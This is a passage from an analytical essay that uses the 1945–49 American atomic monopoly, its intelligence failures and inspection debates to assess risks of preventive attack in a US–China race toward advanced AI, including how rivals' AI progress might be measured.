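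Officials also doubted that a few bombs would decide a war. Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, finds that until about 1950 American and Soviet military planners expected atomic bombing alone to leave a world war undecided. This reduced the expected gain from an American strike and made the first Soviet bomb look like a small shift in power rather than a sudden jump. The first Soviet bombs did come slowly, with enough plutonium for the second only on 1 November 1949 and for the third on 28 December. NSC 68, the review of American strategy that followed the Soviet test, placed the danger of a surprise nuclear attack on the United States four or five years ahead.

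The chiefs' 1946 paper only partly fits this account. It warned that relatively few bombs, if they reached their targets, could kill millions and destroy a large part of a country's critical industry, and that the United States was especially exposed because its industries were centralised. The chiefs could believe this and still doubt that the bomb would defeat the Soviet Union. On that view, the danger from an eventual Soviet arsenal was much greater than the benefit of the American one. That should have strengthened the motive for prevention, but only for people who expected the Soviet arsenal soon.

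### What the Soviet Union did while it was behind

Stalin had known about the American project through his spies well before Hiroshima, but he had no means of attacking it and hurried his own instead. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, he signed a decree that set up a crash programme run by a special committee under his security chief, Lavrenti Beria. In 1946 the Soviet government set a target date that the project missed by twenty months, according to Holloway. If the project had met that date, the monopoly would have ended around New Year 1948, when the chiefs were asking Truman what to do about the Bikini report.

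Spying saved the Soviets time. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a description of the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki, and the device the Soviets tested in 1949 followed that design closely.

In public Stalin pretended not to care about the atomic bomb. He told the journalist Alexander Werth in September 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves and could not decide a war. In private he had called for "tenacity and steadfastness". His diplomats had already been stubborn at the foreign ministers' meeting in London in September 1945, although the Americans had hoped the bomb would make them more compliant. Holloway attributes this stubbornness to a fear of seeming weak and inviting more pressure.

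In Fearon's model, the rising state avoids attack by conceding as much as it can to the declining state until it is strong. Stalin instead conceded little, and in 1948 he blockaded Berlin. He may have thought an American attack unlikely; Holloway finds that few people expected a new world war soon. Or he may have thought that concessions would encourage an attack, a possibility the model leaves out because its governments know each other's resolve. The Soviet Union got through its weak years without conceding much, which is a reason for caution in reading the model as a description of how governments behave.

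### The leader, the laggard and the state in decline

In 1945–49 the leading state was also the one in decline, because its advantage could only shrink. But a state that is behind can also be in decline. In July 1945, just before the first American test, the Soviet Union was behind and about to fall suddenly further behind. By Fearon's reasoning, it then had the motive for preventive war, but it had no way to act on that motive.

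Many AI scenarios resemble the situation that July. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to threaten or sabotage a rival that is close to dominance. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* describes China attacking the United States if it expects an American system that would confer a decisive strategic advantage. The essay calls this attack pre-emptive, but it would be preventive. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's commitment problem to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and argues that the risk of war in that period is significant.

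The leading country may also have a motive to strike. In a commentary on the military uses of AGI, LawAI suggests that a country with AGI, which could therefore expect to win a war against anyone, might attack before its rivals develop their own. The United States was in this position in 1946. The important difference is that a country attacked now might have nuclear weapons.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper for the research organisation RAND, compared the two motives across three scenarios. They judged the probability of war low in absolute terms, but higher as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reports the same finding for preventive attacks in general, including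 strikes short of war.

Their framework has four variables: the characteristics of the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of the available ways of preventing it, the costs of those ways, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. Conflict here includes the rival making excessive demands once it is stronger. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the four variables in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*.

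Three of the variables correspond closely to parts of Fearon's model. The shift in power corresponds to the gap between p1 and p2, and cost to c. Effectiveness is an assumption, since a victorious war in the model always ends the rivalry. The two approaches differ most on the fourth variable. Fearon's rising state always takes everything it can get, so conflicting demands are certain. Burdette and Demelash allow for a state that does not expect this of its rival. Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952, and Washington had never treated the prospect of a British bomb as a reason for war. Groves, too, had exempted trusted allies. Because hostility matters as much as capability here, measuring the AI gap between the United States and China is not enough to estimate the risk of an attack.

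There are good reasons to expect the leader to be more tempted to strike than a laggard. A state that already has AGI knows that it works and what it would lose by sharing it, and may also have gained better weapons. A laggard must decide whether to go to war over a system that does not exist yet. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that policymakers without concrete evidence are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They are less confident that neither would go to war if a rival's AI were plainly improving itself quickly, and point out that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

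The atomic monopoly is consistent with Burdette and Demelash's finding, since Americans rather than Soviets discussed a preventive war and then did not fight one. But it is not an independent test, because the Soviet Union never had the means to strike first, and its restraint therefore does not show what a lagging state that could strike would have done.

### How large, fast and lasting a shift leaders expect

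Burdette and Demelash thought preventive attack most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops it first. How the atomic case applies to AI depends mostly on these beliefs.

In late 2026 the American lead in AI is only months long. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated early in the year that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. The best publicly released Chinese models are still some months behind the strongest American ones. Outsiders cannot measure the gap exactly, because the leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released. The American atomic monopoly lasted four years, and many of the people who held it expected it to last much longer.

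A lead of months could increase the danger or reduce it. The leader would have little time to use its advantage, which adds urgency. But the state behind could expect to catch up soon, so it would have little to fear from waiting. Which effect matters more depends on what a state could do with AGI in a few months.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects separate papers written for RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Fearon, one of the contributors, doubted that a few months would be enough to turn advanced AI into military power. An AI system might design a superb drone swarm, but somebody still has to build the factories, and an army has to make thousands of decisions before it can use the drones. Large organisations make such decisions slowly because their members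 have different goals and different information. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, did not expect AGI before the 2030s and assumed that economies and armed forces would then need more than a few years to adopt it widely. AI has advanced so fast since he wrote that his forecast about adoption is safer than his forecast about when AGI will arrive.

The atomic monopoly supports Fearon on this point, because the United States was slow to turn the bomb into a usable force. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, likewise separates the race to build the most advanced AI from the contests to put it to military and economic use. A country could win the race to build it and still do badly at using it.

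Software is an exception to the argument from slow adoption, because a program that finds weaknesses in an enemy's networks needs no factory. Fearon allowed that an AGI that could block every hostile intrusion while disabling the enemy's command systems might greatly strengthen conventional operations, at least in the short run, but he did not know whether this was realistic. AI research may be another exception. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in building AI, and say this is arguably the early stage of a process in which each generation of systems speeds up the next. If that happens, a seven-month lead could grow instead of closing, and the slow climb in Fearon's arithmetic would become the jump.

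Fearon argued that the shift in power would be limited mainly because of nuclear weapons. To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, a state would need either to destroy all its weapons in one attack or to build a near-perfect defence. Thousands of untested steps would have to go right, and the rival could respond with decoys, hidden weapons or bombs smuggled in by sea. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Unlike a declining state in the 1995 model, a nuclear-armed laggard can therefore credibly threaten to resist later, at least on matters vital to it, so it has much less reason to fight now. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* similarly concludes that in conventional war, armies adapt to one another and even a perfect intelligence would seldom win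 easily.

This argument is persuasive about capabilities but less reassuring about what governments will decide. A government that wrongly believed its deterrent was about to fail would have the same motive to strike as one that was right. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, warned of this, and Mueller thought that leaders' expectations mattered more than the true rate of progress. Clark pointed out that officials who come to understand how powerful AI may be are also more likely to think it worth attacking, so informing them carries a risk.

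In September 2026 President Donald Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and claimed that the United States was leading China and would continue to do so. The first statement describes a decisive shift in power. The second makes the American motive for attacking much weaker, because a leader who expects to stay ahead sees no need to strike before the advantage is lost. Groves's mistaken estimate that a Soviet bomb was twenty years away had the same calming effect.

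In a 2025 exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants first received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months. They concentrated on improving the government's understanding of frontier AI at home and abroad. This is mildly reassuring about how officials might react to a sudden Chinese effort, although people in an exercise do not have to live with the consequences of waiting.

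China's behaviour gives little sign that its leaders think they must win or be ruined. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Mueller suggested that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans get there first, then copy the results and put them to better use. In that case, attacking American laboratories would harm China's own plans. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

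Rendall and colleagues also warn that a race could end with humanity losing control of AI. A government that shared this worry would object to a rival's project for a reason other than fear of domination. It would have grounds to seek a joint agreement, because its own project would be dangerous too. But it might also want to stop the rival by force, and even a trustworthy promise from the rival not to exploit its lead would not remove the worry.

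Public statements are poor evidence of what Washington or Beijing privately expects. Stalin dismissed the bomb in interviews while his scientists worked to a deadline to build one, and American officials could not have learned from those interviews when their monopoly would end.

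## What can be known about a rival's project

A government that intends to stop a rival's project by force has to know where the project is and how close it is to success, and the rival will try to hide both. The government can gather intelligence without the rival's consent, or send inspectors if the rival agrees. The United States wanted to do both in the Soviet Union, but it never got inspectors in, and its intelligence officers expected the Soviet bomb to come years later than it did.

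### What Washington knew of the Soviet project

The CIA analysts who followed the Soviet project were physicists and engineers, many of them veterans of the Manhattan Project, and at first they expected to track it by reading Soviet papers. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) recounts that they soon gave up, because Soviet scientists had stopped discussing atomic research openly when the war began and the security ministry ran the new plants deep inside the country. By March 1948 CIA officers in the field were reporting that no useful scientific information was coming out of the country. The analysts turned to quantities they thought they could measure from outside, above all uranium.

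Prewar geological surveys showed no rich uranium ore in the Soviet Union. The United States controlled nearly all the known ore that was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often held one or two per cent. Britain and the United States had also taken control of foreign sources and restricted exports of processing equipment. The analysts reasoned that a project so short of fuel could be running only a small experimental reactor. They did not know that by 1946 the Soviets were already exploiting deposits in the Urals that were poor by American standards but rich enough to use.

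The best evidence against this reasoning came from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. An engineer there reported that the plant was making very pure calcium, which chemists can use to separate uranium metal from its ore. By January 1947 the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while all of American industry made three to five tons a year. That was too much for any non-nuclear use. Shipping papers later showed three rail cars of it leaving for Elektrostal, a town 40 miles east of Moscow where a team of German specialists was making uranium metal for the Soviets. The quantity implied that the Soviet Union might be producing up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

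The analysts noted in their June 1947 summary that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but they discounted the idea because the estimated ore reserves could not support a project of that size. A CIA scientist of the time blamed hubris. Steury suggests that people trained on hard data did not know what to do with a report from a secret source. The Soviet bomb was also getting little attention. Of about 80 estimates that the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates wrote between 1946 and 1949, none dealt solely with it.

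In its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), the CIA told Truman that it could not determine the project's exact status and still had to estimate Soviet progress from what the Americans, British and Canadians had done. But the Soviets did not have to repeat the American project. They knew that a bomb would work, they could read what Washington had published about it, and they had spies. As late as 1950 the CIA believed that the spying had brought them no benefit.

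By July 1949 the evidence had improved, but the estimate was still wrong. A covering note from the Department of State called that month's estimate the first in which "positive reliable intelligence" supported what had been educated guesses. The intelligence was proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water. Heavy water and very pure graphite are the two materials that can moderate a reactor running on natural uranium, and there were "not even low grade rumors" of suitable graphite. Analysts concluded that if the Soviets were relying on heavy water alone, they could not have a bomb before mid-1951. In fact the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb came from a graphite reactor near Chelyabinsk in the Urals, as the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* explains, and that reactor had already been running for a year.

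The note also explains that the analysts assumed the Soviets would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly, because the estimates were used by military planners, who prefer to be safe. Even with that assumption, the analysts expected the Soviet bomb later than it came.

### How the air force caught the test

Detecting a finished bomb proved easier than tracking the development of one. According to Burr (2009), Dwight Eisenhower, then army chief of staff, ordered the air force to build a detection system in September 1947. The system was meant to catch radioactive debris on filter papers mounted outside high-flying weather planes. Crews tried it during American tests at Eniwetok in the Pacific in 1948, and by spring 1949 an interim network was operating routinely.

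On 3 September 1949 a plane flying from Japan to Alaska brought back a filter paper that measured 85 radioactive counts a minute. Northrup and Rock, whose account appeared in the CIA's classified journal, record that the air force had lowered the alert level from 100 counts to 50 only a month earlier. Under the old rule that paper would not have triggered an alert, but a second one from the same flight, at 153, would have. This was the network's 112th alert, and the previous 111 all had natural causes. Over the next two weeks 92 special flights collected more than 500 radioactive samples, 167 of which measured above 1,000 counts. British planes and navy rainwater collectors also found radioactive traces. Chemists established that the debris came from a plutonium bomb that had exploded in the last days of August.

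The network had nearly lost its funding. The Research and Development Board, which controlled military research budgets, cut the original $30 million request to $12 million and then to $6 million. Its consultants recommended further cuts on 12 September, while the planes were still collecting samples, and within days the board ordered spending to stop. The air force persuaded the board's chairman, Karl Compton, to reverse the order. The first-strike law that Compton's Bikini board had proposed would have been useless without some means of learning about an enemy's preparations, and the network was one of the few that worked.

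On 9 September the CIA's director reported the contamination to Truman, giving as his first hypothesis "An atomic explosion on the continent of Asia", according to History News Network's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* (2019). On 20 September a panel under Vannevar Bush wrote to the air force supporting the finding that the Soviets had exploded a bomb. On the same day, in Intelligence Memorandum 225 (CIA 1994), the CIA's estimates office still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb and supposed that Soviet production reactors were probably still being designed or built.

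Burr explains that the office had lost touch with the agency's scientific intelligence work. The memorandum is therefore poor evidence that anyone who had seen the samples doubted them, but it shows how long an estimate can persist inside a government after the facts have disproved it. The revised version, the CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949), followed on 25 October. It worked back from the explosion and concluded that a production reactor must have been running since about October 1948, only four months after the actual start.

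### What a planner could have aimed at

If Truman had asked in the summer of 1949 for a plan to destroy the Soviet bomb project, a planner could have named Elektrostal, and Sukhumi on the Black Sea, where other German scientists were working on separating uranium isotopes. He could also have named the Bitterfeld works and the uranium mines in Saxony and Czechoslovakia, all outside the Soviet Union. The Department of State note mentions evidence of a finished plant that looked built for extracting plutonium, but it gives no location and warns that analysts might have misread the evidence.

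This list is biased toward sites where the Germans worked, because Western intelligence had found Elektrostal and Sukhumi largely by following them. Some had come home from job interviews in the Soviet Union and talked, and others had written letters to their families that censors let through. The reactor near Chelyabinsk was a Soviet undertaking, and none of these estimates located it. Bombing Elektrostal would have hurt the project, but the reactor already had its fuel.

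Choosing when to strike was no easier. The most important Soviet step was starting the reactor in June 1948, but Washington did not learn of it until analysts inferred it from the debris of a bomb. The Americans could reliably detect only a test, and a test meant that the rival had succeeded. Even then, the debris did not show where to strike. The air force chief of staff could place the explosion only "over the Asiatic land mass". Northrup and Rock describe how analysts later re-examined acoustic records and located it at Semipalatinsk, which was a test site, not a factory.

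In September 1949 the Soviet Union had just used its only bomb in a test and was weeks away from having the plutonium for another. It was a better time to disarm the country without facing atomic retaliation than anyone in Washington realised. Officials had misjudged the date of the first bomb by several years, so they had no reason to trust their own judgement about whether a second existed.

### Why inspection alone would not do

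Inspection seemed to offer information that intelligence could not provide. In March 1946, before the Baruch Plan, a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. The board started with the same idea as most people, that every country would promise not to make bombs and inspectors would check that it kept the promise, but unanimously rejected it.

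The consultants' main objection to relying on inspection was that making fuel for power and making fuel for bombs involve mostly the same steps. An inspector at a reactor producing plutonium for electricity would see the same activity if the plutonium were meant for weapons, because only the owner's intentions would differ. Inspectors would have to cover every stage from the mine onward and know the work as well as the people doing it. The consultants cited an estimate that guarding against diversion at a single diffusion plant, which separates the uranium used in bombs, would take 300 inspectors, who would have to check individuals as well as meters. Few good scientists would want such a job, and those who took it would fall behind the science and not know how to look for a factory built on a principle they had never heard of. A country that doubted its neighbour's good faith would also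 have a reason to start its own secret programme, which would add to the suspicion.

The consultants proposed sorting activities by danger instead. An activity was dangerous if it solved, or with small changes could solve, one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into uranium-235 or plutonium of sufficient quality and quantity, and building the weapon. They classed uranium mining, enrichment, running plutonium reactors and research on atomic explosives as dangerous. They considered small research reactors and the medical use of radioactive tracers safe. Power reactors were also safe, with some supervision, if they ran on "denatured" fuel, which was mixed with a substance that made it unusable in any known bomb. The consultants thought that a country that diverted the fuel from one such reactor might still need two or three years to make a few weapons.

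The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed that an international authority own and run all dangerous atomic activities, while countries did the rest under licence. Inspectors would then have to find a forbidden activity rather than prove its purpose. If only the authority could lawfully open a uranium mine, anyone else's mine would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. The report called such violations "danger signals" and said they should come early enough for other nations, "alone or in concert", to act. Governments can thus create a threshold for action by agreeing to forbid an activity whose purpose would otherwise be open to argument.

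The scheme depended on uranium being the only natural substance that could maintain a chain reaction, and on rich deposits occurring only under special geological conditions, so that the authority would know where to look. The consultants wrote that protection would have been vastly more difficult if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron. They also warned that the line between safe and dangerous would move as the science advanced. It did, as when the United States exploded a bomb made from reactor-grade plutonium in 1962, which undercut much of their hope for denaturing.

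The Joint Chiefs of Staff had been more pessimistic in January 1946. They wrote that no system of inspection could be completely effective in a world of fully sovereign states, and that "ninety-nine percent effectiveness is no guarantee". The weak point was diversion, because a country that had fissionable material for peaceful use could quickly and secretly turn it into bombs, and even excellent inspectors might miss a diversion made gradually over a long period.

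The argument is stronger for atomic bombs than for most weapons, since the chiefs believed that relatively few of them could cripple a country. But it sets a standard that no agreement could meet. One per cent of a large programme might be several bombs or too little plutonium for one, so the percentage is not useful until the amount is specified. The chiefs still wanted to continue every effort to reach an agreement, because they saw an arms race as the certain alternative.

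### Baruch's penalties and the Soviet refusal

Baruch kept most of the consultants' scheme but added penalties that no veto could block. He also added a list of offences, which included illegally possessing an atomic bomb, separating bomb material, seizing the authority's plants, and running dangerous projects without a licence.

Moscow had several reasons to refuse. It expected the Americans and their friends to outvote it if it lost its veto. Gromyko told the Security Council in 1947 that an agency with the right to own and manage plants would interfere in the internal life of states. It would have, and the plan's supporters intended it to. The order of the steps was a stronger objection, because Soviet mines would have come under foreign control while American bomb factories were still at work. In his letter sending the consultants' report to the secretary of state, Acheson explained that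 the transfer of physical control would begin with raw materials, move on to industrial plants and reach explosives last, and that the United States need not stop making bombs at the outset.

Surveying the mines and plants would also have given Washington much of the target list it lacked. A Soviet officer could have worried about this even if American officials did not intend it, because a country without atomic bombs depends heavily on its enemy not knowing where to strike.

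The Joint Chiefs of Staff had already concluded that control would have to be backed by force. Because nobody could rely on inspection, they wanted all countries to treat a violation as an act of war, even if the violator was a great power. They admitted that applying this rule would most probably plunge the world into atomic war, but still thought the system vital. They also raised the possibility of making the United States trustee of the world's atomic bombs, with the right to use them, alongside other countries' forces, to destroy any unauthorised bomb factory. They doubted the Soviet Union would agree.

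Under that arrangement, bombing a rival's plant would have been law enforcement instead of preventive war, though the plant would have been just as dangerous either way. A refusal to sign also helps the advocate of force. It seems to show that the rival has something to hide, and it appears to exhaust the peaceful alternative, which is why Russell's ultimatum made the refusal of inspection the ground for war. But a refusal is weak evidence of a bomb project, because a country may also turn inspectors away to hide its weakness from its enemies or because it distrusts the body that sends them. The Soviet Union had all three reasons at once.

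The Bikini board wrote its report six months after the United Nations commission adopted the Baruch Plan, with the Soviet Union abstaining. The law it proposed looks rather like Baruch's list of offences, except that Congress would take the place of the United Nations, and the United States alone would judge offences and enforce the law.

### When uncertainty prevents an attack and when it invites one

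Ignorance held the United States back because planners had no reactor to aim at and no date to beat. It can also push a government toward a strike. Once the Soviets had tested a bomb, American estimates swung from too low to too high. Burr reports that in October 1949 air force intelligence credited the Soviets with the ability to deliver atomic bombs to the American Northwest. A joint estimate of June 1950, in the same CIA collection as Memorandum 225, gave them 10 to 20 bombs by the middle of that year and 25 to 45 a year later. By the end of 1951 they had only a handful that they could deliver. The analysts were not much better informed than before the test, but they had underestimated the Soviets once and did not want to do so again.

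Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro built a model of war around this problem in *Known Unknowns* (2014). Fearon takes the power shift as given, but in their model the rising state chooses it by investing in weapons, and the other state may not see the investment. If the investment is fully visible, the threat of preventive war deters it and there is no war. If it is hard to see, the rising state is tempted to finish arming before the other state can respond, and the other state may attack without proof that it is arming.

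A simplified version of their game shows the mechanism. Suppose a secret weapon would raise the rival's payoff by 10 and lower the watcher's by 10. Building it lowers the rival's payoff by 3. An attack stops the project but lowers the watcher's payoff by 4 and the rival's by 10. If the rival builds, the watcher finds proof with probability s; otherwise there is no proof to find.

In the first case, the watcher attacks only if it has proof. The rival then expects a payoff of (1 − s) × 10 − s × 10 − 3 from building, or 7 − 20s, so it builds only if s is below 0.35. Quite modest intelligence is therefore enough to keep the peace, as long as the rival knows about it.

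Now let s be 0.2. If the watcher never attacked without proof, the rival would certainly build, and the watcher, knowing this, would attack. If the watcher always attacked, the rival would save the cost of building, and the attack would be pointless. No fixed policy is stable, so each side has to be unpredictable. The rival builds with probability 0.45, and the watcher attacks half the time when it finds nothing. Neither can then do better by changing its strategy. The watcher attacks a rival that has built nothing in about 27 per cent of cases.

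The model's numbers shouldn't be taken literally, but its structure helps explain 1949. In the model, poor intelligence is most dangerous when war would do the watcher little harm compared with the loss it would avert. If the harm from war rises from 4 to 12, the watcher never attacks, even with proof, and the rival completes its project without a war. That is closer to what happened. The model also assumes that the watcher knows how little it sees. The CIA's analysts thought they saw rather well, and their misplaced confidence in the uranium figures reduced the pressure for war in 1948.

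### What an outsider can see of an AI project

Much of an AI project is hard to hide. Training the largest models takes great numbers of specialised chips, housed in buildings that show up on satellite photographs along with their substations and cooling equipment. Analysts can estimate a site's capacity from these photographs. They can also follow sales records, because a few companies make most of the advanced chips, though smuggling and the renting of foreign data centres make the count less certain. During the atomic monopoly, by contrast, American planners could not find the Soviet reactor in the Urals.

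But the map does not show what the chips are doing. An improvement to an algorithm may exist only in a few researchers' heads and a file of code. A model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned in training, fit on a few disks. A company can also use a new model inside its own laboratories, perhaps to design the next one, months before it sells access to anyone. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in an essay of 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September. Someone watching the data centres would not necessarily have noticed, because the same chips could have gone on serving customers.

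Estimating a rival's AI progress by counting its chips would repeat the mistake of the uranium estimate. In its work on an index of model capabilities, Epoch AI separates gains due to more computing power from gains due to better software, and finds that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. An analyst who assumes that a rival uses its chips as Americans do will underestimate a rival that has found a method needing less compute, just as the CIA underestimated the Soviets by assuming that they needed American-quality ore. The count would also miss smuggled chips, as the uranium estimate missed the Urals deposits.

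A rival's AI project is also harder to assess than a bomb programme. However skilled its makers, a bomb needs a minimum amount of plutonium or uranium-235, and a programme with less than that is harmless. The compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability keeps falling, and nobody knows how far it can fall. The Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946 based its plan for international control on the fact that uranium had no substitute. Advanced chips are scarce and distinctive enough to support a partial version of that plan, but every improvement in software makes control of chips a little less effective.

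### Whether there is a threshold

An atomic explosion is a distinct event, and anyone downwind can collect evidence of it. AI may offer no such event. CNAS divides the approach to AGI into four phases: both the United States and China are pursuing it, one is on the cusp, one has it, and both have it. It concedes that the phases might blur together if AGI's emergence is "neither discrete nor observable". That would be a problem for its proposed exercise on when Washington might intervene against a Chinese project, because a government that cannot tell whether its rival is on the cusp cannot decide when to act on that basis. CNAS also recommends tracking both the inputs to AGI and key performance thresholds, and this tracking would have to come first.

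Lawmakers have tried setting thresholds based on inputs. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. This threshold is precise, but a model trained below it next year may be more capable than one trained above it last year.

OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed measuring the model instead. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggested on 22 November that developers use perplexity as a common yardstick and as a basis for shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after its initial training (pretraining) and before the later stages that turn it into a product. The model is given a passage it has never seen and assigns a probability to each fragment that actually comes next. The average negative logarithm of those probabilities is the "loss", and perplexity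 is the exponential of the loss. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

The Rupture Brief gives some of OpenAI's figures, which the company measures on its own unpublished code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 by the time models were beginning to solve open problems in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, equivalent to going from nearly three equally likely continuations to about two. Under the proposal, laboratories would not go past an agreed limit until their methods of monitoring AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

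The measure has an advantage over counting chips because it reflects software improvements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator from the evaluation group METR who thought it "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason but was unsure that it was the right metric for pacing.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December with his company's own loss curve and several objections. Each company measures loss on its own code, so a loss of 0.76 at OpenAI is not equivalent to 0.76 at Anthropic. More seriously, the measure misses much of what makes a model capable. GPT-4o and o1, two older OpenAI models, have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The difference arose after pretraining, largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers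 reward its best attempts. A cap on pretraining alone would push companies to do more of this, and Kaplan thought this might be more dangerous. A company could also easily evade a cap by making its model look worse than it is, for instance by testing it on harder text.

These objections concern rival companies in one country. Washington and Beijing face a further difficulty, because progress is measured inside the laboratory and only its owner can see the results. Pachocki hesitated to publish OpenAI's figures because they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Acheson's committee had the same worry in 1946, when it calculated that the disclosures needed just to discuss its plan might shorten a capable rival's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year.

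Kaplan proposed to solve the problem of checking by placing outside evaluators within the companies, but a foreign government would still have to decide whether to believe them. In 1946 the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought that no great power was likely to trust reports from inspectors of other nationalities, and that Americans would be no more willing than anyone else to let such inspectors into their own plants.

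## What a strike could achieve and what it would cost

Even if American intelligence had found the plutonium reactor near Chelyabinsk in the spring of 1949, Truman would have had no way to destroy it in a limited strike. The only war his officers had planned against the Soviet Union would open with weeks of atomic bombing of Soviet cities, during which they expected the Red Army to take most of Western Europe. A government that wants to stop a rival's AI project today can choose milder measures, some of which the rival might never notice, but the rival may also have nuclear weapons.

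### Bombs, bombers and crews

For most of the monopoly the United States had very few bombs. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released the official stockpile figures in 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013). The Department of Energy (1993) count is lower than the one in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a table in a standard reference work of historical statistics.

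| Year | Bombs, Department of Energy | Combined yield, megatons | Bombs, Gartner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

Part of the difference is probably due to dates. The official figures agree with mid-year counts, such as Battle's fifty for June 1948. *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad 1994) puts the stockpile at about 100 at the end of 1948, close to Gartner's number. The official series is safer to use. In both series, Washington had fewer than a dozen bombs in 1946 and about two hundred when the Soviets tested their first.

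Even these numbers overstate the force's strength, because the bombs were stockpiled as parts. The Mark 3, the only type in service in 1948, took 39 men more than two days to assemble, and late in 1947 the armed services had two teams trained to do it. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept the parts on American territory and would hand them over only on the president's order. Crews would then have had to fly them to bases overseas and assemble them there. During the Berlin blockade, the airlift was already using much of the military's cargo fleet.

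Aircraft were scarce too. According to Battle, 22 B-29s could carry an atomic bomb in 1947. Strategic Air Command (SAC), the force that would have delivered it, had half the men it needed that year. By 1949 SAC had newer bombers, but only 44 per cent of its aircraft were ready for combat. General Curtis LeMay, who took over in October 1948, dismissed the senior officers, saying that he had no time "to distinguish between the unfortunate and the incompetent". Even so, SAC took several years to become the force it is remembered as.

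The B-29 did not have the range to attack the Soviet Union from the United States, so planners needed foreign airfields, many of which were poor. The Cairo–Suez region had only one runway longer than 7,000 feet, and planners doubted that it could support a B-29 carrying an atomic bomb. Air force leaders privately admitted that some crews would have to fly one-way missions.

General George Kenney, LeMay's predecessor, saw this slowness as a reason to strike first. *The Early War Plans* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2012) quotes his letter to Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief of staff, in which he worried about how much time would pass between the alarm and the first atomic strike. Because the delay would be so hard to shorten, he wanted the country to re-examine its attitude to preventive war, a term he thought wrong "because we are already at war". He had a point, since a government that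 starts a war can choose the date and do the slow work beforehand. But that work included moving bombers and bomb parts to foreign airfields, which Soviet agents might have noticed.

### What the war plans would have done

All the joint war plans of the period assumed that the Soviet Union or its satellites would start the war. But a preventive war would have used the same bombs and aircraft, and probably the same target lists, so the plans are the best guide to what it could have achieved.

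The chiefs' planners began the Pincher studies in 1946. Gentile describes a plan to bomb much the same industries as in Germany and Japan, including oil, transport, tanks and ball bearings. The air force's part concentrated on seventeen cities that held two-thirds of Soviet oil production. The planners counted 113 Soviet divisions and 84 from satellite countries against 17 Western ones. They expected the Red Army to overrun most of the continent and hoped at best to hold on in Italy or Spain. Another 1946 plan required 196 atomic bombs, about twenty times as many as existed.

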